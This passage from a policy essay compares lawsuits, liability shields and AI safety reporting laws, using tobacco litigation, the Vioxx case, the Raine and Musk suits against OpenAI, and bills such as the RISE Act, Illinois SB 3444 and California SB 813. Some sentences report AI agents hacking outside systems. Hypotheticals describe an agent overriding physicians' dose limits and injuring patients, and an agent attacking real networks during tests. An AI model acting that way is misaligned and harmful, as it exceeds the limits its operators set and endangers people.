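Some of those files appeared within weeks. An anonymous sender delivered about 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In one of them, written in 1963, the company's top lawyer called nicotine addictive. The papers came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had secretly copied them while working for a law firm that was sorting the company's documents for litigation. The first breakthrough was therefore a leak, but Williams had access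 to the papers because of the lawsuits.

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the major tobacco companies in August 1994. The plaintiffs alleged consumer fraud and antitrust violations and sought to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Their lawyers asked for research, marketing plans and correspondence going back decades, and obtained about 35 million pages. The judge also made the companies hand over the computerized indexes they had built for their own defense, without which the plaintiffs could hardly have searched so many pages.

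The companies withheld many documents as confidential legal advice. That protection does not apply if a client uses a lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud. The court decided that this exception covered about 39,000 of the documents, and the companies had to release them in April 1998 after the Supreme Court refused to intervene.

The documents showed what the companies knew about addiction and disease while they denied both in public, and how they studied young smokers. A 1978 memo from the cigarette maker Lorillard, for example, called high school students the base of its business. After a trial of more than three months, the companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate. They agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion and the insurer $469 million.

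The settlement also required the companies to pay for a document depository in Minneapolis that would stay open to the public for ten years. Another depository, in Guildford, England, held the files of British American Tobacco. In November 1998, 46 other states and the industry signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which required the companies to put their documents on public websites until 2010 and to add material from later suits. Schwartz, Goldberg and Appel (2009) put the agreement's value at $246 billion, which includes the separate settlements with Minnesota and three other states.

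UCSF collected the files in an online archive, now called Truth Tobacco Industry Documents, which opened in 2002. It contains more than 14 million documents that anyone can search for free, and researchers have used them in more than a thousand publications. The World Health Organization used industry documents in a 2000 report on how tobacco companies had worked to undermine it, and its members adopted a tobacco control treaty in 2003. The US government also relied on the documents when it sued the industry for racketeering. In 2006 a federal judge ruled in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

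No reporting law has revealed as much about an industry's internal thinking as Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco companies. But Minnesota could afford years of litigation, and its lawyers negotiated for public access to the documents as well as money. A family that needs compensation may not be able to refuse a settlement that keeps the documents private.

Schwartz and colleagues criticize the kind of suit that Minnesota brought. They argue that governments sometimes use such suits to make companies pay for risks the companies cannot control, even when the companies did nothing wrong. They compare this to charging a careful brewer for the harm that drinkers cause. The objection is weaker in the tobacco case, because the documents were evidence of deception. It matters for AI because a model's behavior depends on its users as well as its developer.

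### What AI and social media cases have brought out

Two recent lawsuits and the litigation over social media give an early idea of what discovery can reveal about technology companies. *Raine v. OpenAI* is the suit by Adam Raine's parents, introduced earlier. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI, which he helped found, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In the social media litigation, families, school districts and states accuse Meta, YouTube and other companies of designing products that harm children.

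| Case | Document or testimony | When it surfaced | Known before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm | August 26, 2025 | No. The family had the conversations before it sued |
| Raine | Successive versions of OpenAI's rules for model behavior, which the family says weakened protections on suicide | October 2025 | Yes. OpenAI had published the rules |
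| Musk | A 2017 email in which two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk they feared he would gain absolute control over advanced AI | November 2024 | No, though OpenAI had released other founders' emails that March |
| Musk | Sutskever's deposition about a 52-page memo in which he accused chief executive Sam Altman of a pattern of lying | November 2025 | Partly. Journalists had reported that Sutskever had gathered evidence against Altman |
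| Musk | Brockman's private notes from 2017 on turning OpenAI into a for-profit company | January 2026 | No |
| Social media | Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness | November 2025 | No, though a 2021 leak had revealed other Meta research on teenagers |
| Social media | Testimony by a former Instagram safety chief that accounts could break rules on sexual solicitation 16 times before suspension | November 2025 | No |
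| Social media | Mark Zuckerberg's trial testimony, in which lawyers showed him an internal estimate of 4 million Instagram users under 13 in 2015 | February 2026 | Partly. State attorneys general had alleged in 2023 that Meta knew of millions of such users |

The Raine case has so far revealed more about one user's conversations than about OpenAI's internal decisions. The family did not need discovery to get the conversations, and it took much of its account of the company from public sources. OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides are describing the same conversations, so the company's internal tests and messages could matter a great deal, because they would show whether staff knew that such reminders failed in long exchanges.

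Musk's suit drew extensively on OpenAI's private records. Because it is a dispute about control and money, its documents contain little about dangerous capabilities or test results, but they do bear on whether the company's leaders can be trusted to carry out a safety framework. In 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist thought that the chief executive misled colleagues, an opinion that no transparency report would have included. The public learned of it in detail only because Musk had a grievance and enough money to litigate it.

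The social media files come closest to safety information in the sense used here. In Project Mercury, Meta tested its own product and got a troubling result. The plaintiffs say the company then buried the study. Meta says that it stopped the work because the method was flawed, and that participants' existing opinions of Facebook had influenced their answers. Readers could weigh both accounts only when a court unsealed the plaintiffs' brief five years after the study.

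Juries have acted on this kind of evidence. In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties in a case the state brought. A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about a young woman who had used their products since childhood. Zuckerberg also had to answer questions in front of a jury at trial.

Suits against chatbot companies can follow the same path if they survive a motion to dismiss, as a product liability claim did in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. (How much of the discovery material the public then gets to read varies widely, as the narrow redactions in the Tumbler Ridge cases and the secrecy of many settlements show.)

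### Applying old law to AI

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new and complex situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He said suits could be based on state injury law or the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

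Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more worried about gaps in current law. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, might do something that would be a crime if a human did it. "And yet no one could be liable under current law", Weil told Bloomberg, as quoted by Stanciuc. The main federal hacking law, for instance, requires proof of intent. Responsibility is also unclear when one company builds a model and another deploys it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for the damage or how careful a developer has to be.

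In a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed that courts treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that a developer would pay for the harm it caused however careful it had been. He would also change punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe earlier, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Ordinary damages give a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts, because it could not be made to pay for the harm afterward.

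Suppose, hypothetically, that a flaw in a model has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $5 trillion ÷ 50,000, or $100 million. Suppose the flaw also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a minor accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. If the court adds $2 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected payment is $2 billion ÷ 20, also $100 million. The developer then has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million on removing the flaw.

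Under this system, a plaintiff would have to show how likely the catastrophe was. The developer's risk estimates, and its employees' arguments about them, would become central evidence in a case about a small accident. Discovery could then cover the dangers that frontier AI laws were written to address. But the probabilities would be very uncertain, and courts would have to depart from current law, which generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, which would rule out a $2 billion award for most minor accidents.

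The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for strict liability in July 2026. In its summary of the bill, the institute argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because a few laboratories hold the evidence of negligence (Future of Life Institute, 2026). This is a good argument for compensating victims, but strict liability may make lawsuits a worse source of information. Because a strict liability claim doesn't depend on how careful the developer was, the developer can object that its internal debates about safeguards are irrelevant, and a judge may limit discovery to the accident and its cause. Plaintiffs would win more easily but might learn less. In a claim for negligence or punitive damages, what the company knew remains relevant.

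### Bills that would make suing easier

A plaintiff who cannot see the company's files must still write a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss. Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009 made this harder by requiring complaints to contain plausible factual allegations. Zambrano notes that concern about the cost of discovery contributed to these decisions. A law that reduces what the plaintiff must allege can therefore bring out more information by letting more cases reach discovery, even if the law has no disclosure provisions.

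The AI LEAD Act is the most detailed federal proposal. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Injured people could sue for negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific one, according to the law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would help plaintiffs when even a model's developers cannot fully explain its behavior.

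The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Deployers, the businesses that put a model to use, would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit liability. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers now use such terms to shift responsibility to smaller firms, which have little ability to test the underlying model.

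The bill would create a federal right to sue, bringing AI much closer to the privately enforced statutes that Zambrano had in mind. Developers would learn what counts as reasonable from verdicts, since the bill would not prescribe any safety steps. Encode AI, a sponsor of SB 53, endorsed the bill. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Encode's Adam Billen called it a way to avoid repeating Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many suits over what their users post. A guest post published by the product liability blogger Bexis (2025) was more critical, noting that the bill's findings seemed to rest on chatbot suits in which no court had yet decided who was liable.

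In the fall of 2026, after several developers disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, two proposals addressed AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill covers both criminal and civil liability.

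On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A third party could be a company whose computers somebody else's agent had broken into. The developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. Like the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the draft could therefore give plaintiffs less reason to examine the developer's internal decisions.

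Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Lawsuits under this duty would still focus on what the company could have foreseen, and therefore on its records.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

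MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and other states that would apply product liability to AI. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the website Humanoid Liability. A company can still argue that it was not careless or that its system did not cause the injury.

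### Injury, cause and time

Supporters of reporting laws object that a lawsuit requires an injured person and an identifiable cause, and takes several years. In the cases that worry them most, it is hard to find an injured person, identify the cause or wait that long.

A court will usually hear a case only from someone who has suffered harm or is about to. According to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers were skeptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster, although a group of nonprofits tried in November 2026. Supporters of lawsuits reply that smaller harms tend to come first. If a model breaks into one company's network, that company can sue long before a model shuts down a power grid, and discovery in its case can expose the weakness that would allow both. States can sue too, as Minnesota did, without waiting for an individual victim to come forward.

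The recent hacking incidents only partly support this reply. They created potential plaintiffs, but the developers announced many of the incidents themselves. A victim who does not know that an AI agent was responsible would not know to sue its developer.

Even an obvious injury can be hard to trace to whoever caused it. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* gives the example of pollution from many smokestacks, where matching each sick person to a chimney is wasteful. Courts have occasionally let plaintiffs recover damages without identifying the company responsible. Many women who took DES, a drug prescribed during pregnancy, could not say which company had made their pills, and their daughters later fell ill. California's Supreme Court let the daughters recover from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. But Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) note that, with a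 few exceptions, state high courts have refused to extend this rule to asbestos, lead paint, tobacco and other products.

Harm involving AI may be easier to trace in one respect, because developers often keep logs that can link an output to a model and a user. The chatbot cases have strong evidence of this link because the families have the conversations. But if a criminal uses several models to plan an attack, or runs an open model on a private computer, there may be no single company to blame and no log to request.

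The slowness of lawsuits is a harder objection to answer. Smokers sued for four decades before the public could read the industry's files, and Project Mercury took five years to become public. An AI model may be obsolete by the time a jury hears about it. Supporters can point out that regulators are often slow too, as the history of drug labels shows, and that Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. Lawyers have also moved faster against AI companies than they did against cigarette makers. The Raines, for example, sued less than five months after their son's death.

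Lawsuits also have an advantage with rare dangers because, according to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, handling very unlikely events in court after they occur may be cheaper than writing and enforcing rules for all of them in advance. The same work cautions that this approach fails when a company is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Even the richest AI developer could not pay for a large enough catastrophe, and anything its files revealed afterward would come too late to prevent the deaths.

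## The case for giving liability protection in return for disclosure

People who rely on lawsuits want developers to expect that an opponent will one day read their files. Supporters of a liability shield worry that this expectation may discourage developers from documenting problems. A developer that records or publishes a weakness in its model creates evidence for the next plaintiff, so its lawyers may advise it to write less. Supporters therefore propose giving some protection from lawsuits to companies that open their records to the public or to an independent examiner.

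### Why protection might bring out more

Uncertainty about liability may lead a company not to sell a useful product, and nobody can sue over a product that was never sold. For example, the developer of a tool that helps radiologists find tumors cannot tell in advance how a court would divide the blame between the company and a doctor who trusted the tool, and the answer may differ from state to state. The developer may build something else, and the patients whose tumors the tool would have caught won't know about it. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, thinks the patchwork of state rules "discourages investment in professional-grade AI", according to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), a statement from her office.

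The argument about candor applies more directly to safety information. Suppose a company's testers find that its legal research tool invents a court case in 1 of every 80 long memos. Lawyers using the tool would check their citations if they knew that figure. But a plaintiff could use it to prove that the company knew of the defect, so the company's lawyers will prefer a vague warning that the tool can make mistakes. If the company had to publish the figure to get liability protection, its lawyers would want to publish it.

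A voluntary trade also avoids some of the constitutional objections that xAI has raised against California's training data law, because a company that wants to keep its secrets can decline the protection. Under *Monsanto*, a company that accepts publication in return for a benefit would have little basis for a takings claim, so a legislature might be able to obtain information by offering protection where requiring disclosure would be legally risky.

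Supporters have offered little evidence of how large these effects are. Lummis's bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), contains a finding that unclear liability "impedes the responsible integration" of AI into professional work. The finding gives no example of a company withholding a product or choosing not to record a test.

### Who wants protection, and from what

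Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses their tool and the tool makes an error. The professional would stay responsible for the advice. VentureBeat called it the first stand-alone bill to pair conditional liability protection with a transparency requirement, in *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The drafters consulted the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast AI 2027, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, so people worried about extreme risks had some part in the bill.

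OpenAI backed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would protect developers from suits over catastrophes. (SB 315, the law Illinois later enacted, has a nearly identical title.) Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. The bill's sponsor described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". In May 2026 the company told the Illinois Senate that it did "not support the liability safe harbor", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. It said it had testified for the bill as a step toward harmonized national standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbor. But immunity was the main effect of the bill it had supported.

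In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposed letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies authorized by the government. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability when a customer misused its model, though civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. Ball also argued that these private bodies could pass safety findings between competitors, who may violate antitrust law if they share them directly.

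Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has taken the idea to state legislatures. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman wants companies that volunteer for certification in a risk area, such as children's safety, to get some liability protection in exchange, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Fathom sponsored California's SB 813. It told lawmakers that it was one of only a handful of organizations that could qualify as certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Fathom takes no money from corporations, but its own bill would have given it an official role.

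### The bills compared

The table covers the RISE Act, SB 3444, SB 813 as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a later bill based on the same idea as SB 813.

| | RISE Act (federal) | SB 3444 (Illinois) | SB 813 as introduced (California) | HB 628 (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harms covered** | Errors when a licensed professional uses the tool to serve a client | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it | Any personal injury or property damage | Personal injury or property damage from a risk that an IVO verified |
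| **Protection** | Immunity | Immunity | Complete defense | Presumption against liability |
| **Conditions** | Publish a model card and specification before deployment; tell professionals about known limits and failure modes | Publish a safety protocol and follow it before release; publish a transparency report at release | Valid certificate at the time of the injury | Valid verification at the time of the injury |
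| **Who verifies** | Nobody | Nobody | Private body designated by the Attorney General | Private body licensed by the Attorney General |
| **Redactions** | Trade secrets unrelated to safety, with a written justification | Model security, trade secrets and "proprietary information", with no justification | No developer report to redact; the certifier reports aggregated information | The IVO may redact trade secrets, personal data, and competitive or security details from its yearly report |
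| **What removes the protection** | Recklessness or willful misconduct; a missed update that causes harm | Recklessness or intent | Intentional misconduct; loss of the certificate before the injury | Clear and convincing proof of serious misconduct, or of misleading or disobeying the IVO, that caused the injury |
| **Fate** | In committee | Returned to committee in May 2026 | Enacted in September 2026 without the shield | Three hearings in March 2026 |
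| **Source** | U.S. Congress | Illinois General Assembly | California Senate Judiciary Committee | Ohio General Assembly |

### The RISE Act

The RISE Act would require some disclosures that go well beyond those in the state laws. One is the model specification, which includes the system prompt (the hidden instructions a model receives before a user's first message), any written principles the developer used in training, and the guidance it gave to the people who rated the model's answers. Readers could compare what the developer wanted the model to do with what the model does.

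The act also gives developers 30 days to update their documents after they deploy a new version or discover "a new and material failure mode", even if nobody has been hurt. A company that found its medical tool confusing two drug names would have to meet that deadline or face suits over injuries that the delay caused. California, New York and Illinois would not treat such a discovery as a critical safety incident.

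The model card is a weaker requirement. The developer must describe its tests, limitations and safeguards at least as rigorously as its "industry peers" do, so thin cards would meet that part of the definition if every company published them. No one would check the card against the test records unless somebody was injured, the developer claimed immunity and a judge had to decide whether the developer qualified.

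The shield doesn't cover ordinary consumer use, so it would not affect a case like the Raines'. It also leaves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation in place. The bill is still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, an unofficial tracker.

### Illinois's SB 3444

SB 3444 would protect a developer only when the harm was large. If an AI agent broke the law on its own and seriously injured 99 people, they could sue the developer for negligence, but if it injured 100, they would have to prove that the developer had caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Gabriel Weil, who wants larger damages for near-catastrophes, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind.

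The bill does not require anyone outside the developer to check the protocol or the report. The protocol must describe "whether and how" the developer uses third parties to assess its risks, and a developer could comply by writing that it uses none. The bill also does not penalize a false report. It forbids false statements only in a certificate about an agreement with a federal agency, and it sets no penalty for those either. A victim could argue that a false summary of test results is not the summary the bill requires, but the text doesn't settle the point.

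Two other provisions weaken the bargain. The developer only has to have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so one that promised to monitor the model afterward and then stopped would apparently keep its immunity, unless a court found the lapse reckless. A developer that complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counts as compliant in Illinois. California already requires the largest developers to publish documents of this kind, so they could have gained immunity without disclosing anything new.

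Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Secure AI Project said that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll question, as the group described it, didn't mention the reports that companies would publish in return, so the poll measured opinion on immunity more than on exchanging immunity for disclosure. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). SB 315 requires compliance audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

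### California's SB 813 and the bills that followed

McNerney's first version offered the broadest protection. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate was a complete defense for the developer and any business that used the model, except against a claim of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that puts certified driving software into its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then kills a pedestrian, the family cannot recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee added that businesses would have a reason "not to examine the potential dangers" of certified software, because ignorance would protect them from a claim of intentional misconduct.

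In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Plaintiffs could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence, and the change removed protection for businesses that only used the model. The May version still contained the presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026 the list of provisions in the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) no longer included it.

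The technology industry opposed the bill both with the liability shield and without it. In 2025, the trade group TechNet objected that the certifying bodies might leave out industry's perspective. In 2026, after the shield had been removed, it complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". Companies evidently did not want protection from lawsuits on just any terms.

Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It leaves certification voluntary and gives a state agency until 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. If somebody sues, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law largely adopts the position of the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs and had argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh compliance with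 good standards in this way.

Ohio's bill gives developers substantial liability protection on the condition that they are honest with the verifier. A developer can lose the presumption if it hid a material fact to win verification or failed to tell the IVO about a newly identified risk. The injured person must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard in civil cases, and must also prove that the failure caused the injury. Fathom and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified in favor of the bill. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists no hearing after March 17.

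Other states have been more cautious. Fathom (2026) reported that Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot program for up to five IVOs, in which verified companies get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, and that Virginia ordered only a study. Since 2025, the legal protection offered to companies has mostly shrunk from immunity to evidence they can use in court.

Another problem with voluntary certification is that liability protection is worth most to the companies with the most dangerous products. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year and removes all liability. A careful developer that expects to pay $5 million a year in damages would stay out, while a careless one that expects to pay $200 million would gain $180 million by joining. Certifiers therefore need to reject careless developers, but developers choose and pay their certifier, and the Judiciary Committee's analysis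 warned that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Ohio's bill partly addresses this by requiring the Attorney General to revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified causes a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, although the IVO may get a chance to fix the problem first.

### One accident under each rule

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that controls infusion pumps in hospitals. Before release, the developer simulates 200 night shifts, and in three of them the agent exceeds the maximum dose set by a physician. The testers blame a fault in the simulator. The developer reports that the agent stayed within its limits in 98.5 percent of shifts and was less reliable on long ones. This is true, but it omits that all three failures were overdoses in which the agent overrode a physician. An IVO certifies the agent based on the same summary. One night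 the agent seriously injures 130 patients in several hospitals.

Without liability protection, the patients would sue under ordinary injury law and ask for the test records. If their case survived a motion to dismiss, they would probably find the three runs, and a jury could decide whether the testers had been careless to disregard them.

Under the RISE Act, the outcome would depend on what the developer knew, because the act requires documentation of "known" failure modes. If the testers had recognized the pattern, the company never qualified for immunity. If they sincerely attributed it to the simulator, the company has a good claim to immunity, and the patients would have to sue the hospitals and physicians instead. The patients could also argue that the act doesn't apply, because no professional was exercising judgment while the agent changed doses overnight.

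SB 3444 requires the developer to publish only a summary of its results, which it has done. The injuries count as a critical harm if the agent acted without meaningful human involvement and a person who did the same would have committed a crime, such as criminal negligence. The patients would then need facts suggesting recklessness, and the best of these are in records they have not seen. The agent's autonomy strengthens the developer's claim to protection under SB 3444 but weakens it under the RISE Act.

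The original SB 813 would end the case against both the developer and the hospitals, despite the incomplete summary, because nobody intended any harm. Under the April 2025 amendment, the three runs could rebut the presumption of due care, so the patients would have a strong reason to request them. In Ohio, the patients would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the developer left out something material and that the omission led to the overdoses. Under the SB 813 that California enacted, the jury would weigh an audit done to a recognized standard along with the other evidence.

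### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan had a law of this kind for more than 25 years. Passed in 1995, it barred injured patients from suing a drug maker if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and the company sold it with the approved label. No other state went as far. The law made an exception for companies that intentionally hid or misrepresented required information, if the truth would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval.

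That exception soon became almost useless. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), a case about bone screws, the Supreme Court held that patients cannot sue a company for defrauding the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. In 2004 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan applied this reasoning to the state's exception and ruled that patients could use it only if the FDA itself had found fraud. An appeals court in New York disagreed two years later, in a case brought by Michigan patients who had taken the diabetes drug Rezulin. The Supreme Court split 4–4 in 2008 and left the conflict unresolved.

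Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims. Michigan's attorney general sued to recover what the state had spent on Vioxx for poor patients, but a state appeals court ruled in 2011 that the immunity blocked even that suit.

Lawsuits elsewhere brought out internal Merck files, which Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used in a 2008 article in the medical journal *JAMA* to examine two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. Merck's internal analysis in 2001 had found significantly more deaths among patients on the drug. The figures Merck sent the FDA that year used a different counting method that made the risk look smaller. Merck rejected the criticism. By Psaty and Kronmal's account, the company had given an expert regulator accurate but incomplete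 numbers, and discovery in the lawsuits revealed the rest.

Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023. Pfizer had announced in 2007, while the law was in force, that it would close its large research center in Ann Arbor. The closure is weak evidence about whether shields encourage innovation, because the immunity depended on where patients sued, and a company could benefit from it without doing any research in Michigan.

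The precedent is worse for some AI bills than for others. SB 3444 has no counterpart to the FDA's review and no exception for deceiving anyone. Ohio's exception for misleading an IVO would probably survive *Buckman*, because a state may police fraud on a body it licenses. Such an exception would be less secure if a state's shield relied on federally licensed verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. Replacing immunity with a presumption doesn't remove the problem. Texas presumes that FDA-approved drug warnings are adequate, and in 2012 a federal appeals court restricted its exception for fraud in the same way.

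### Whether a shield would hide false reports

Critics object that giving companies liability protection in return for honest safety reports removes the means of enforcing that honesty. Outsiders usually learn that a report was false from internal files that plaintiffs obtain in discovery. If the protection ends the case before discovery, a false report protects the company as well as an honest one.

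Supporters can point out that the RISE Act still allows fraud claims and that every version denies protection for intentional harm, but a plaintiff needs evidence to use these exceptions. Federal courts require a complaint to describe an alleged fraud in detail, including what was false and why. A family that has read only the published report can rarely do this without a leak or a whistleblower.

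A better reply is that an independent examiner can replace the plaintiff's lawyers. An IVO with access to the test records could compare them with the company's claims before anyone was hurt. This works only if examiners are competent and see everything. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes a letter in which business groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". Defenders of the RISE Act and SB 3444 also can't make this reply, because neither includes an examiner.

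Liability shields also still allow some lawsuits, and discovery in those can expose a false report. Under the RISE Act, a patient can still sue the doctor, who has good reason to blame the tool and can subpoena the developer's records. Under SB 3444, people hurt in smaller accidents can still sue the developer. In the Vioxx litigation, patients in other states obtained the documents that Michigan's patients could not seek. But a federal shield cannot rely on lawsuits in other states as a state shield can. The RISE Act would override state law within its scope, so no patient in any state could sue an immune developer over the same error.

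SB 3444 and Ohio's bill require the injured person to prove that the developer behaved badly enough to lose its protection, even though the developer holds the evidence. A legislature could instead make the developer prove, from its own test records, that its report left out nothing material. The plaintiff's lawyers would see those records, and discovery would be limited to that question until the judge ruled on it. An honest company would face a shorter and more predictable case, which is most of what supporters of liability protection say they want.

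## The case for combining reporting duties and lawsuits

A legislature can also require reports without limiting lawsuits. Supporters think reports and lawsuits each reveal information the other misses, and that records from one can make the other more effective. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan backs both the CLAIM Act on liability, which Wu reported, and the FRONTIER Act on reports and audits.

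### How one route can help the other

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a shipping company's network while doing an unrelated task. The developer's transparency report had described the risk of this behavior as low and named the outside firm that tested for it, so the shipping company's lawyers know which test to ask about and whom to subpoena. The raw results show that the agent attacked real systems in 6 of 40 trials. Once those results are in the public court record, a state attorney general can seek a penalty for a misleading report, and the next auditor knows where to look. The lawyers might never have heard of the test if the report hadn't disclosed it, and it took their lawsuit to give anyone outside the developer a reason to doubt that the risk was low.

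Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster is a warning against relying on formal compliance alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the oversight system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while everyone followed procedure. Lawyers trying to prove negligence look for that kind of knowledge, though the Japanese case does not show that they would have found it in time.

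Reporting duties and lawsuits complement each other only where they concern the same danger. In the United States they mostly concern different dangers, because the state reporting laws don't cover the suicides at issue in many current lawsuits. The main overlap is hacking by AI agents, which can be a catastrophic risk under the state laws and can also injure a company that can sue.

### Shavell's four factors

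*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favor liability and the other two favor regulation, but frontier AI fits this pattern only partly.

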